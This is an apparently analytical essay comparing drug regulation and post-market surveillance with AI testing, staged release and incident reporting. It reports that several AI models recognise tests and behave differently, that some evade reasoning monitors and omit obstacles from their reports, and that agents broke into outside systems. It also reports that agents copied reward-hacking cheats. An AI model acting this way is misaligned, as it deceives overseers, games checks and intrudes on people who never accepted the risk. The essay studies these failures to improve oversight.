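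Some failures depend on circumstances that every run shares. On the night the clocks go back, one hour occurs twice, and a badly designed pump agent might give that hour's dose twice. If the developer simulates 60,000 nights without a clock change, the test cannot reveal the mistake. In use, it would affect every patient on the same night. A drug trial has some protection against this because its patients differ physically and start on different dates in different hospitals.

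The result also applies only to the version tested, and developers release new versions quickly. OpenAI published *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on the model's tests and risks, on September 3, followed by *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) on October 7, *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on October 26 and *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on November 17. These four reports came out within 11 weeks, less than half the time that ICH E1 recommends most long-term patients take a drug. Developers can repeat automated tests at this pace, but a trial that measures patients' health takes too long.

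### Models that recognize a test

An AI model can detect signs that it is being tested and behave differently. A pill has the same chemistry in a trial as in a pharmacy, although patients may take it more carefully when researchers are watching.

Williams and colleagues measured how easy those signs are to spot. They had GPT-5.2 judge whether each transcript came from a test or from ordinary use. It labeled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from traditional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of those from real traffic. In its reasoning, it mostly mentioned obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. The simulated conversations, which began with real users' messages, looked about as natural as real traffic.

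A model that can recognize a test when asked won't necessarily behave differently because of it. But in 62% to 76% of alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers and users intend, the model reasoned about how someone was overseeing or grading it. It did so in 0.12% of real conversations.

Newer models have made the problem worse. According to Transformer, the outside evaluator Apollo Research found that GPT-6 Astra recognized tests so often that its low rate of misbehavior was not substantial evidence about its alignment. A few days after release, OpenAI added a similar caution to the model's system card that a lack of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. GPT-6.2 Astra again showed more signs of test recognition, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning, according to its system card, quoted in *GPT-6.2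 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

A model's ability to recognize tests matters more for some failures than for others. A model that does not know a drug interaction will get it wrong whether or not it recognizes the test, so 60,000 questions about interactions remain useful. But 60,000 obvious tests may be of very little use if the concern is that the model will deceive users or exceed its instructions when it thinks nobody is checking.

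### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to estimate rare failures without waiting for them to happen. A model can answer the same question differently each time, so a question that produces a harmless answer in a test may still have a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a harmful one. The researchers call this chance the question's elicitation probability, and they found that the highest elicitation probability in a set of questions rises predictably as the set grows.

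Here is an invented example of the calculation. The table lists the probability for the most dangerous question in samples of different sizes.

| Questions | Probability for the most dangerous one | Zeros | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 4 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 3 | Measured |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 180 | 2.25 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 50 | 1.69 | Forecast |

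"Zeros" means the number of zeros in the odds, or −log₁₀ of the probability. It falls by a quarter between the first two rows, and the forecast assumes that it keeps falling by a quarter each time the number of questions grows tenfold. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit this pattern to the ten highest probabilities in the test.

Researchers tested the forecasting method on questions designed to get Claude models to explain how to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 questions to forecast the risk from the most dangerous of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. They also forecast how many questions in a larger set would be highly likely to produce harmful content when none in the test had been. Those forecasts were typically off by a factor of six or seven.

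Errors of that size are acceptable when a forecast serves as an early warning, but not when it is used to certify that a system meets a limit. If the limit is 1 in 20,000 and the estimate could be off by a factor of ten, an estimate of 1 in 40,000 can't show that the true rate is below the limit, while an estimate of 1 in 100 is a good reason to stop. The method also assumes that test questions and real questions come from the same source, but Jones and colleagues point out that attackers may adapt and that users may find new uses for a more capable model. They tested forecasts over at most a thousandfold increase in scale, so extending the forecasts to billions of questions assumes that the trend continues beyond the range they tested.

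Later work has reduced the number of samples needed. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) creates a deliberately unsafe version of a model, which gives harmful answers more often, and then corrects for the difference. If the unsafe version is 100 times as likely to give a particular harmful answer, each such answer counts as one hundredth of an answer. The paper estimates probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, whereas the rule of three would require 30,000 samples with no harmful answers to rule out a rate that high.

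Another approach breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) used it to study prompts that make a model produce extremely long answers, which waste computing power. The method starts with random prompts, keeps those with the longest answers, generates similar prompts, and repeats. If each round keeps the tenth of prompts with the longest answers, five rounds reach answers so long that a random prompt has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing one. The method needed as few as 200 evaluations and worked on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) applied a related technique to the internal activity of very small models to estimate probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion.

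These methods get more information from small samples without making the samples more representative. Eshra and colleagues took their prompts from a mathematical procedure, not from users, and they warn that their probabilities do not estimate how often the behavior occurs in deployment. A hospital could use such a method to compare two models, but it would still need cases from its own patients to find out whether either meets its limit.

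### Releasing in stages

The most direct way to get representative cases is to use the product on real ones, with enough supervision to catch failures. Developers can also use the rule of three to decide how fast to expand. After n clean cases, the failure rate is probably below 3/n, so the next m cases should bring fewer than 3m/n failures on average. If each stage has as many cases as all the earlier ones combined, the average is at most about three failures per stage. Eight such stages after an initial 250 cases would bring the total to 64,000, enough to test the pump against its limit. Three failures would be tolerable if they were errors in notes that a doctor could correct later, but not if each one injured a patient, so a pump would need a separate safeguard at every stage.

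The UK may adopt a formal version of staged release. On September 10, 2026, an independent commission set up a year earlier by the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates drugs and medical devices, published its recommendations in *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026). Under the central proposal, hospitals and clinics would use a new AI model under close supervision and tight limits until it had proved safe enough for fuller authorization. The MHRA's announcement, *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), compares this to the L-plates that British learner drivers display on their cars.

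According to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, the early users could be healthcare providers that have shown they are ready for AI. This makes sense for safety, but it shares a weakness with drug trials. A well-staffed hospital with good records will catch mistakes that a busy clinic would miss, so success at the hospital may not carry over to the clinic. A later stage should therefore include some ordinary clinics before the regulator lifts the L-plate restrictions.

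The scheme would also miss some products unless the law changed. HTN cites recent MHRA guidance under which tools that only transcribe or summarize consultations for a clinician to review are not medical devices, so the note-taking tool used as an example here would probably need no authorization. The commission wants to update the definition of a medical device. The government has not yet responded. In the official announcement, Jennifer Dixon of the Health Foundation, a charity that did research for the commission, questions whether the health service has the staff and systems to monitor AI at the necessary scale.

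Utah has already started a staged release. In January 2026, the state let the company Doctronic use an AI agent to renew prescriptions for 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression (*Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, 2026). The agent cannot start a new drug, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances. According to Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, doctors check the agent's decisions for the first 250 patients before any prescription goes out, and check the next 1,000 afterwards. Fortune (2026) instead reports that doctors review the first 250 renewals in each category of medication and then 10% of later ones.

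In the first five months, the agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor, according to TechTarget. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that doctors agreed with 91% of the agent's recommendations, so they disagreed in about 6.5% of all cases. The failure rate could be lower than that, since two careful doctors can also disagree about a renewal. It could also be higher, since the reviewers worked for Doctronic and doctors who see a machine's recommendation first tend to go along with it. Having independent doctors decide before they see the agent's answer would be more informative. Utah's Office of AI Policy has begun an independent review.

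The thresholds require too few cases to reveal rare dangers. Even if all 250 patients in the first phase had clean results, the failure rate could still be as high as 1.2%. At that rate, about 12 of the next 1,000 patients would get a wrong renewal before a doctor looked at it. After 1,250 clean cases, the rate could still be as high as 0.24%, or about 1 in 400. That may be acceptable for unnecessary renewals, but it is far too high for missed interactions that could kill the patient. The state could require more cases for drugs for which a wrong renewal is especially dangerous, which would be easier under the version that Fortune describes.

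Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot, and its members said they had been blindsided, according to Medical Economics' *Can AI safely renew your patients' prescriptions?* (2026). ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations* reports that the Office of AI Policy replied that doctors were still reviewing every recommendation. That reply is a good answer only for the first phase. According to Healthesystems, Doctronic must send the state monthly reports with the number of renewals accepted and denied and the doctors' decisions. Those reports would be more useful if the state had announced in advance what rate of disagreement would stop the pilot from moving to the next phase.

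### A developer's own bar

Outside medicine, the developer usually decides whether test results are good enough. Reuters reported on September 28, 2026, that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within the tasks users had authorized.

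OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November instead. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the new model scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work. But in two tests, it more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked its work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's standard evidently does not require a new model to match the old one on every test.

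The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a company can refuse a release without a regulator, even when refusing costs it money. The decision also rested on firmer evidence than a decision to release would have, because a developer observes deception in tests directly, while a model that behaves well in a test it recognizes may behave worse elsewhere. A model might conceivably misbehave because it has concluded that the situation isn't real, but few developers would want to rely on that explanation.

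In Benamouzig and Carpenter's terms, OpenAI both chose the minimum experiments and held the veto. A company in that position can lower its standard when a competitor gets ahead, and outsiders may not notice. Publishing the standard before the test is a partial remedy. OpenAI has already done something similar for GPT-5.4, when Williams and colleagues publicly registered their forecasts before looking at the real rates. It could also register the highest rate it would accept for each kind of failure.

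## Surveillance after release: reports, signals and withdrawal

A company may test a drug on 1,500 people and then sell it to millions, so regulators expect to learn about some of its harms only after approval. Post-market surveillance is the collection and analysis of that later evidence. AI products need it at least as much, because they change quickly and tests before release can miss how they behave in real use.

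### From a report to a withdrawal

Drug surveillance usually begins with a spontaneous report, in which a doctor, pharmacist or patient who suspects that a drug has harmed someone reports it without being asked. Most people tell the manufacturer. According to De's (2018) presentation for the FDA, *FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS) Public Dashboard*, 95% of reports reach the agency through companies. A company has 15 days to pass on reports of events that are both serious and unexpected, and it sends the rest at regular intervals.

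The FDA then searches the reports for signals, which are patterns that make a link between a drug and an event plausible enough to investigate. It lists new signals every quarter. FDA's *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks* explains that listing a drug does not mean it causes the harm.

To find out whether it does, investigators can read the case reports, compare the health records of similar patients who did and did not take the drug, or ask the company for a new trial. If the drug seems responsible, the FDA can change the label, restrict access, suspend sales or withdraw the drug.

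Collecting reports is cheap. The FDA handled about 6 million reports a year in seven systems that cost $37 million a year to run, or about $6 per report, until it began merging them into one in March 2026.

### A signal worked through

One common way to look for a signal is the proportional reporting ratio. It compares the share of a drug's reports that name an event with the same share for other drugs. Here is an invented case:

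| | Reports naming the event | All reports | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drug | 20 | 500 | 4% |
| All other drugs | 100 | 20,000 | 0.5% |

The ratio is 4% ÷ 0.5% = 8. *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation* (Evans, Waller and Davis, 2001) sets three minimum criteria for a signal: at least 3 cases, a ratio of at least 2, and a chi-squared value of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how poorly chance explains the difference. It is about 100 here, so the drug easily meets the criteria.

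The ratio does not mean that the drug makes the event eight times as likely, because the table counts only reports, not how many people took the drug. The 20 cases would be 1 in 500 if 10,000 people took it, and 1 in 500,000 if 10 million did. *Disproportionality Analysis of the Five Most Widespread Neurological Effects of COVID-19 Vaccines* gives the missing number of users as the reason such ratios cannot estimate risk.

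The ratio can also rise when a drug is safer. Suppose this drug caused fewer headaches and rashes, so people reported 80 other complaints instead of 480. The same 20 cases would then make up 20% of its reports, and the ratio would be 40.

Publicity has a similar effect. If a lawsuit made doctors eight times as likely to report this event when a patient was taking this drug, the ratio would be about 8 even if the drug were harmless. The disease being treated may also cause the event. Evans and colleagues tried their method on 15 new drugs in Britain and got 481 signals. On closer inspection, 70% were known side effects, 13% probably came from the underlying disease, and 17% needed further evaluation.

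De notes that reports are especially poor at revealing harms that are common even without the drug. The heart attacks that rofecoxib caused are an example.

### How well drug surveillance works

Most side effects never reach a regulator. *Mining Patients' Narratives in Social Media for Pharmacovigilance* cites Hazell and Shakir's review of 37 studies, in which the median share of reactions that went unreported was 94% overall and 95% for serious reactions. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* reports that only 4% of 674 Canadian cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin comes away in sheets, reached the national monitoring program.

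If 94% of cases go unreported, the 20 reports in the example would represent about 330 cases. But in the middle half of the studies, the under-reporting rate ranged from 82% to 98%, which would mean between about 110 and 1,000 cases. Under-reporting makes the reports useless for calculating a failure rate, although it doesn't distort the ratio if it affects all drugs and events equally.

The FDA acts on most of the signals it publishes. *Characterization and corroboration of safety signals* (2022) followed 603 signals from 2008 to 2019. By the end of 2021, the agency had resolved 413 of them and acted on 78% of those, nearly always by changing the label. In a sample from 2014 and 2015, published research supported the FDA's action on only 17 of 57 signals. The agency may have had evidence that it didn't publish. Adding a warning is also reasonable on evidence too weak to justify a withdrawal,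 although the antidepressant warnings suggest that even a warning can do harm.

Withdrawals are much rarer than warnings. *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds* (Brennan, 2017) describes a study of 222 drugs approved between 2001 and 2010. Over a median of 11.7 years, 32% of them had a safety event. These included 61 boxed warnings and 59 public safety communications, but only 3 withdrawals. The first event typically came 4.2 years after approval, according to Fricker. For cancer drugs that the FDA approved early, based on preliminary evidence, it came after about 2.2 years (*Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval*). Most AI models would be out of date before their first warning even if it took only 2.2 years.

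Companies have also been slow to do the studies they owe after approval. *Development times, clinical testing, postmarket follow-up, and safety risks* (Moore and Furberg, 2014) looked at the 20 drugs the FDA approved in 2008, which came with 85 such commitments. By 2013, companies had fulfilled 26 of them and submitted another 8 for review. *New Drug Postmarketing Requirements and Commitments in the US* (Moneer, Brown and colleagues, 2022) reviewed the wider evidence and found no study in which companies had completed more than two-thirds of their commitments.

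Al-Faruque (2026), in *Study*, reports a newer and much better figure, with companies having completed 76 of 88 trials attached to drugs approved from 2016 to 2023. But those trials covered only 59 of the 370 drugs approved in that period, whereas Moneer and colleagues found that most new drugs come with at least one study requirement or commitment. So the newer study seems to have counted a narrower group of studies. It also found that companies published the results of 94% of the completed efficacy trials but only 75% of the safety trials.

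As with drugs, a promise to study an AI product after release needs a deadline and a penalty for missing it. Carpenter and Ezell point out that a drug company has another reason to behave well, because much of its future profit depends on the same regulator approving its next drug. American developers of general-purpose models don't need this kind of approval.

### What device reports miss about medical AI

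AI sold as a medical device already has a reporting system, but it captures some kinds of failure much better than others. *More than algorithms* (Lyell et al., 2023) analyzed 266 reports to the FDA about machine learning devices. Problems with input data, such as poor images, contributed to 82% of the events. Only 7% of the events involved a mistake in using the device, but those were about four times as likely to do harm.

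The reports probably undercount wrong answers. A technician notices when a scan fails to load, but nobody may notice when the software misses a tumor, and a radiologist who learns of the miss a year later may not connect it with the software. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic et al., 2025) examined the reports on about 950 AI devices and concluded that the reporting system is not good enough to assess their safety.

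### Reporting systems proposed for AI

Copying drug surveillance has had more support than copying drug approval. Carpenter and Ezell note that a US government advisory committee called for an AI adverse event system in 2023. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, written after California's governor asked academics for advice on the most capable models, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) also recommended adverse event reporting. They argued that even perfectly designed safety rules would not prevent every serious harm. They also expected that existing agencies could act on many of the reports, so a state could start collecting them without first creating an AI regulator.

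*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more detailed design. Anyone affected by a particular AI system could report a bad experience with it. An administrator would combine the reports over time to look for patterns, and decide in advance which patterns call for action. The administrator could be the developer, a customer such as a hospital, or an outside body.

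One of their examples is a tool that writes up medical consultations. Doctors would submit comments along with the tool's text and their own edits. No single report would reveal a pattern, but the hospital might discover from many of them that the tool often makes mistakes when a patient must take a medicine on a schedule. The hospital could then tell the developer and warn its doctors.

Dai and colleagues begin with a case where informal reports worked. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and users complained online that it had become absurdly flattering and was encouraging people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI restored the earlier version about a week later. But the flattery affected nearly everyone and made for funny posts. If a tool got doses wrong for patients on dialysis, the errors would affect few people, and reports of them would not spread on social media.

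Existing collections of AI incidents can't fill this gap because they mostly record news stories about many different systems, so they can't show how one system behaves. The OECD's entry *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026), for example, is an AI-generated summary of press coverage. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by an independent evaluator, warns that the public material on an incident often contains very little information.

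A regulator could also apply the proportional reporting ratio to AI, for instance to check whether self-harm accounts for an unusually large share of the complaints about one chatbot. The ratio would work badly for faults that all chatbots share. If 10% of the complaints about every chatbot concerned invented sources, each would have a ratio of 1 and none would look unusual.

### What the law requires

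The main AI reporting laws have short deadlines but cover only severe events. The table compares them with the rule for drugs.

| Rule | What a company must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| FDA rule for drugs | Serious, unexpected adverse events | 15 days |
| | Other adverse events | At regular intervals |
| California's SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents" with the most capable models | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
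| New York's RAISE Act | "Critical safety incidents" at large developers | 72 hours |
| Article 73 of the EU AI Act | "Serious incidents" with high-risk systems | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for the most widespread or disruptive |

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It defines critical safety incidents to include losing control of a model, if this injures or kills someone, and harm from a "catastrophic risk", which is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage. The RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the law applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and the fine for a first violation is at most $1 million. For the smallest of those developers, that is about 0.2% of a year's revenue.

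The European definition of a serious incident is broader. It includes a single death, serious harm to someone's health, serious damage to property or the environment, and a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. But the rules for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027. For medical devices, Article 73 requires reports only of breaches of fundamental rights, because device law has its own reporting system.

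None of the three laws has an equivalent of the second row in the table. If a note-taking tool began to make errors in 5% of consultations instead of 1%, its maker would usually not have to report anything until an error seriously hurt somebody. A regulator could close this gap by asking for regular reports on each important use, stating how many times the system was used, the estimated failure rate and how the company measured it.

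### OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that during an internal evaluation its agents had broken into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI and two independent firms published technical reports in late August, though some matters remained undisclosed (Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

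Outside researchers uncovered a second episode when they found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). They reconstructed deleted pages from the site's edit history. Fortune (2026) reported that others then traced agent activity to a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher, to text-sharing sites, and to Vanderbilt University's public traffic statistics.

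OpenAI already knew about the German wiki episode but had not disclosed it, saying it was "similar to the ones we'd shared" (Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*). That would be a poor reason in drug surveillance, which depends on similar reports because one case of liver failure may be a coincidence but 20 are a signal.

OpenAI accepted that it needed standards for disclosing such incidents and promised to publish them. Some safety researchers doubted that a voluntary framework would be enough, according to Fortune (2026). By October 16, OpenAI had published 19 cases, most of them from May or June (Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, 2026).

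Publishing the 19 cases was useful, but calculating a failure rate also requires the number of tasks the agents carried out. The rate would be about 1 in 53,000 if they had carried out a million tasks, and about 1 in 53 million if they had carried out a billion. The concentration of cases in May and June is also hard to interpret, because the agents may have behaved worse in those months or OpenAI may have searched those months more thoroughly.

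The Australian case shows why a reporting deadline matters. In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, but the government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable" (Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). A breach with minor effects would probably not count as a critical safety incident in California, so even a strict deadline there might not have applied. A better rule would require a company to notify the owner of any outside system that its agent enters without permission, however small the damage.

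### What AI makes easier, and what it makes harder

An AI company can count how many times people used its product, which a drug company can only estimate, so it can calculate a rate directly. It also knows which version produced each answer. If complaints double after an update, it can run the old and new versions on the same inputs and compare the answers.

Finding the cause of a failure is also often easier with AI than with drugs. A doctor who suspects a drug can stop it and see whether the patient recovers, but giving it again to confirm the cause could be dangerous. A developer can rerun the conversation 1,000 times without hurting anyone. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that companies keep the records this requires, including logs of what an agent did and details of the tools it used, and give them to investigators on request.

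Without such a duty, the logs stay private. Outsiders could reconstruct the wiki episode only because the agents had left traces on public websites. They would find no such traces if an agent deleted files inside a company's own network. The logs may also become less informative. According to Fortune, OpenAI found that the written reasoning of its Astra model revealed much less about possible misbehavior than its predecessor's had.

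A patient who takes a prescription drug has a doctor and a pharmacist who might recognize a side effect and report it. Someone who asks a chatbot about a rash at home usually has neither. Users also miss many errors, so complaints and corrections can be badly misleading. Suppose a note-taking tool makes errors in 2% of notes and doctors correct half of them, so the hospital logs corrections in 1% of notes. A year later, the tool makes errors in 4% of notes, but the doctors have come to trust it and correct only a fifth. The hospital now logs corrections in 0.8% of notes, so the tool appears to have improved. The hospital can avoid this mistake by comparing a random sample of notes with recordings.

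Most of these advantages disappear for models whose weights anyone can download. The developer has no logs, does not know how many people use the model, and cannot withdraw it.

### What rate should trigger a withdrawal?

The FDA has no fixed side-effect rate at which it withdraws a drug, for the same reason it has none for approval. The criteria of Evans and colleagues determine only when to investigate. Dai and colleagues want administrators to set conditions for action in advance, but the conditions in their examples contain no numbers.

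The tolerable failure rate from the break-even formula is a natural starting point. For notes that doctors check weakly, it was about 0.7%, or 7 wrong notes in 1,000. A hospital that compares 1,000 random notes a month with recordings could use rules like these:

| Wrong notes in 1,000 | What it suggests | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | The true rate is very likely below 0.7% | Carry on |
| 3–7 | The rate is probably acceptable, but the evidence is weak | Carry on and check more notes |
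| 8–12 | The rate is probably too high, though this could be chance | Keep the tool out of high-risk consultations and check more notes |
| 13 or more | A tool at the limit would do this only about 3% of the time | Withdraw the tool until someone fixes it |

Checking every month creates more chances for a false alarm. A tool that failed at exactly the permitted rate would have about a 28% chance of reaching the trigger of 13 at least once in a year. Raising the trigger to 15 would cut that chance to about 7%, but the hospital would then take an average of 2.3 months, rather than 1.6, to detect a tool failing at twice the permitted rate.

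For more dangerous uses, waiting for a clear pattern would hurt too many people. If an overnight pump agent gives 1 dangerous dose in 20,000 nights, the most its limit allows, it has less than a 5% chance of giving one in its first 1,000 nights. A single dangerous dose that early is therefore good evidence that the agent is over its limit, and the hospital should switch it off while somebody investigates. But if 100 hospitals each ran the agent for 1,000 nights, they should expect about five dangerous doses in total even from an agent at the limit, so they would need to pool their results before drawing conclusions about the rate.

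An update should meet a stricter test, because the old version is usually still available. Suppose the old version of the note-taking tool failed in 0.3% of notes and the new one fails in 0.6%. Both are within the limit, but the hospital should go back to the old version unless the new one has another benefit that outweighs the extra errors. Users lose little in a rollback, so it needs less evidence than a withdrawal that leaves them without a tool.

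## Harms that a failure rate does not capture

A hospital that withdraws its note-taking tool after 13 bad notes in 1,000 assumes that each bad note is a separate event, that any one of them can do only limited damage, and that the people at risk also gain something from the tool. These assumptions hold for most drugs, but some uses of AI break all three. With a drug, one patient's bad reaction does not make the next patient's more likely, unless the factory has contaminated a batch. The reaction can kill at most one person, who took the drug hoping to get better.

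### Failures that happen together

Imagine two AI products that are each used ten million times. The first fails at random in 1 of every 100,000 uses. The second has a 1 in 100,000 chance of containing a hidden flaw that makes every use fail, and otherwise never fails.

| | Separate failures | Shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of failures | 100 | 100 |
| Usual result | 80 to 120 | 0 |
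| Worst realistic case | about 150 | 10 million |

The break-even formula gives both products the same score because it uses only the expected number of injuries. But failures often do more damage when they happen at the same time. Hospitals can treat 100 injured patients over a year, but not ten million in a day. If overwhelmed hospitals made the average injury ten times as harmful, the second product would do ten times as much expected harm as the first.

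The second product's maker would also get no warning, because the product would have a perfect record until the day it failed everywhere. With the first product, doctors would report failures and the maker could fix the cause.

Using several different models limits the worst case. If ten unrelated models each handled a million uses, and each had the same chance of a hidden flaw, the expected number of failures would still be 100. A disaster would be ten times as likely but a tenth of the size, and all ten models would almost never fail together. Real models are less independent. For example, gaps in Wikipedia's coverage of contraindications could affect every model that learned from it.

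### Failures that spread

One failure can also cause another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents. Reward hacking means cheating to pass an automated check. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code would always fail. Vaid instructed the agents not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass, for instance by returning the wrong answer it required.

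Agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time when they worked alone. In teams, they could read a record of their teammates' code, with each submission labeled "accepted" or "rejected". Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Failures can lead to more failures even when they are caught. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, a detection share of over 99%, but 34% of the agents that then saw the cheat in the record still cheated. The break-even formula leaves out this harm because it counts only the time needed to correct a caught failure.

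Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheater. Agents could see the code of six neighbors. On the first problem, the share that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12% when they posted warnings. The cheating rate was 44% for agents next to a cheater and 2% for the others.

The habit of cheating carried over to some new tasks but not others. Within a single conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. But when the networks moved to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

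These results come only from programming problems, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The results also varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat. However, Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

Google DeepMind observed cheating that nobody had planted. In the experiment, 100 agents worked on 71 open problems and shared successful solutions through a library (Import AI, 2026). One agent discovered that it could make an unproved conjecture trivially true by redefining the symbols in the theorem. The cheat spread through the library, and within 90 minutes of the start, the agents had falsely "solved" all 34 remaining problems, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*.

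A simple calculation shows how spreading changes the tolerable rate. Suppose each failure causes R others on average, and each of those causes R more. If R is below 1, one initial failure leads to a total of

1 + R + R² + … = 1 / (1 − R).

If each failure by an AI agent causes an average of R further failures in other agents, and R is below 1, one initial failure leads to an average of 1/(1 − R) failures in total, counting the first. That is 2 failures if R is 0.5 and 10 if R is 0.9. The limit on initial failures has to fall by the same factor, so at R = 0.9 the 0.5% limit for unread notes would become 0.05%. If R is 1 or more, failures can keep multiplying until there are no more agents to affect. Developers can't measure R by testing one agent at a time, so agents that will work in groups need to be tested in groups.

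### People who did not choose the risk

Failures that spread can reach people who have nothing to do with the product. METR (2026) investigated the July attack on Hugging Face and found that agents had come across an unsanctioned message board and then joined the attack. Hugging Face was not a customer weighing the agents' benefits against their risks.

Drug regulators sometimes consider harm to people other than the patient. When the FDA reviews vaccines and other drugs for infectious diseases, it considers the risk that the disease will spread to others. It also counts the misuse of opioids by people who were never prescribed them. In the 2018 SUPPORT Act, Congress recognized that the agency may include misuse in its assessments.

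In principle, the calculation can easily include harm to people other than the patients. Suppose a painkiller does patients 1,000 units of good and 300 of harm, for a net benefit of 700. If pills that reach other people do another 800 units of harm, the result is a net loss of 100. A regulator could do the same calculation for an AI system.

Imposing a risk can be unfair even when the total benefits outweigh the total harms. A patient can refuse a prescription, but the AI Now Institute points out that the organizations that use AI are often much more powerful than the people they use it on. If a fleet of AI-controlled delivery drones served a million customers, and each of the 100 people living beside its depot faced a 1 in 1,000 chance of being killed every year, an average of one neighbor would die per decade. The customers' convenience might outweigh that death in the formula, but the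 neighbors could still reasonably object.

Regulators of other industries often deal with this by capping the risk to any one person. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) report in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that many of them set the cap at a 1 in a million chance of death per year. The drones would exceed that limit by a factor of 1,000, however many customers they served.

### Harm done on purpose

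The FDA can estimate opioid misuse from what has happened with similar drugs. Misuse of AI is harder to predict because attackers look for failures and adapt when a developer fixes them.

A failure rate per request does not by itself show how likely an attacker is to succeed, because that also depends on the number of attempts. Suppose a model wrongly answers 1 in 10,000 dangerous requests. Someone who tries once will almost certainly fail, but an attacker who automates 50,000 different attempts has a 99.3% chance of getting at least one answer, if the attempts are independent. The attacker can then share the wording that worked.

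In some misuse, no single answer looks like a failure. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a hacking group that used Claude for a cyber espionage campaign, which Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The hackers split the work into harmless-looking subtasks and gave them to separate agents. A reviewer who judged each answer by itself might have passed all of them.

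Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, propose measuring expected harm instead. For each type of attack, they multiply three numbers:

attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success.

They then subtract the harm that would occur without AI. For example, 1,000 attempts with a 1% chance of success and $1 million of damage per success would do $10 million of expected harm. If AI raised the number of attempts to 3,000 and the chance of success to 2%, the expected harm would be $60 million, and AI would have added $50 million of it.

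The result also depends on who can use the model. Anterola and colleagues multiply the result by an exposure factor, which is 1 for public access through the developer's servers, lower for restricted access, and potentially higher if anyone can download the weights. In their main cyber estimate, restrictions would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of the public level to keep the added harm below $1 billion a year. They chose many of the inputs themselves and present them as illustrations, so a rule should not be based on that percentage. The structure of the calculation is more useful because it includes restricted access as a factor that changes the harm and that an auditor can test.

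### When nobody knows the probability

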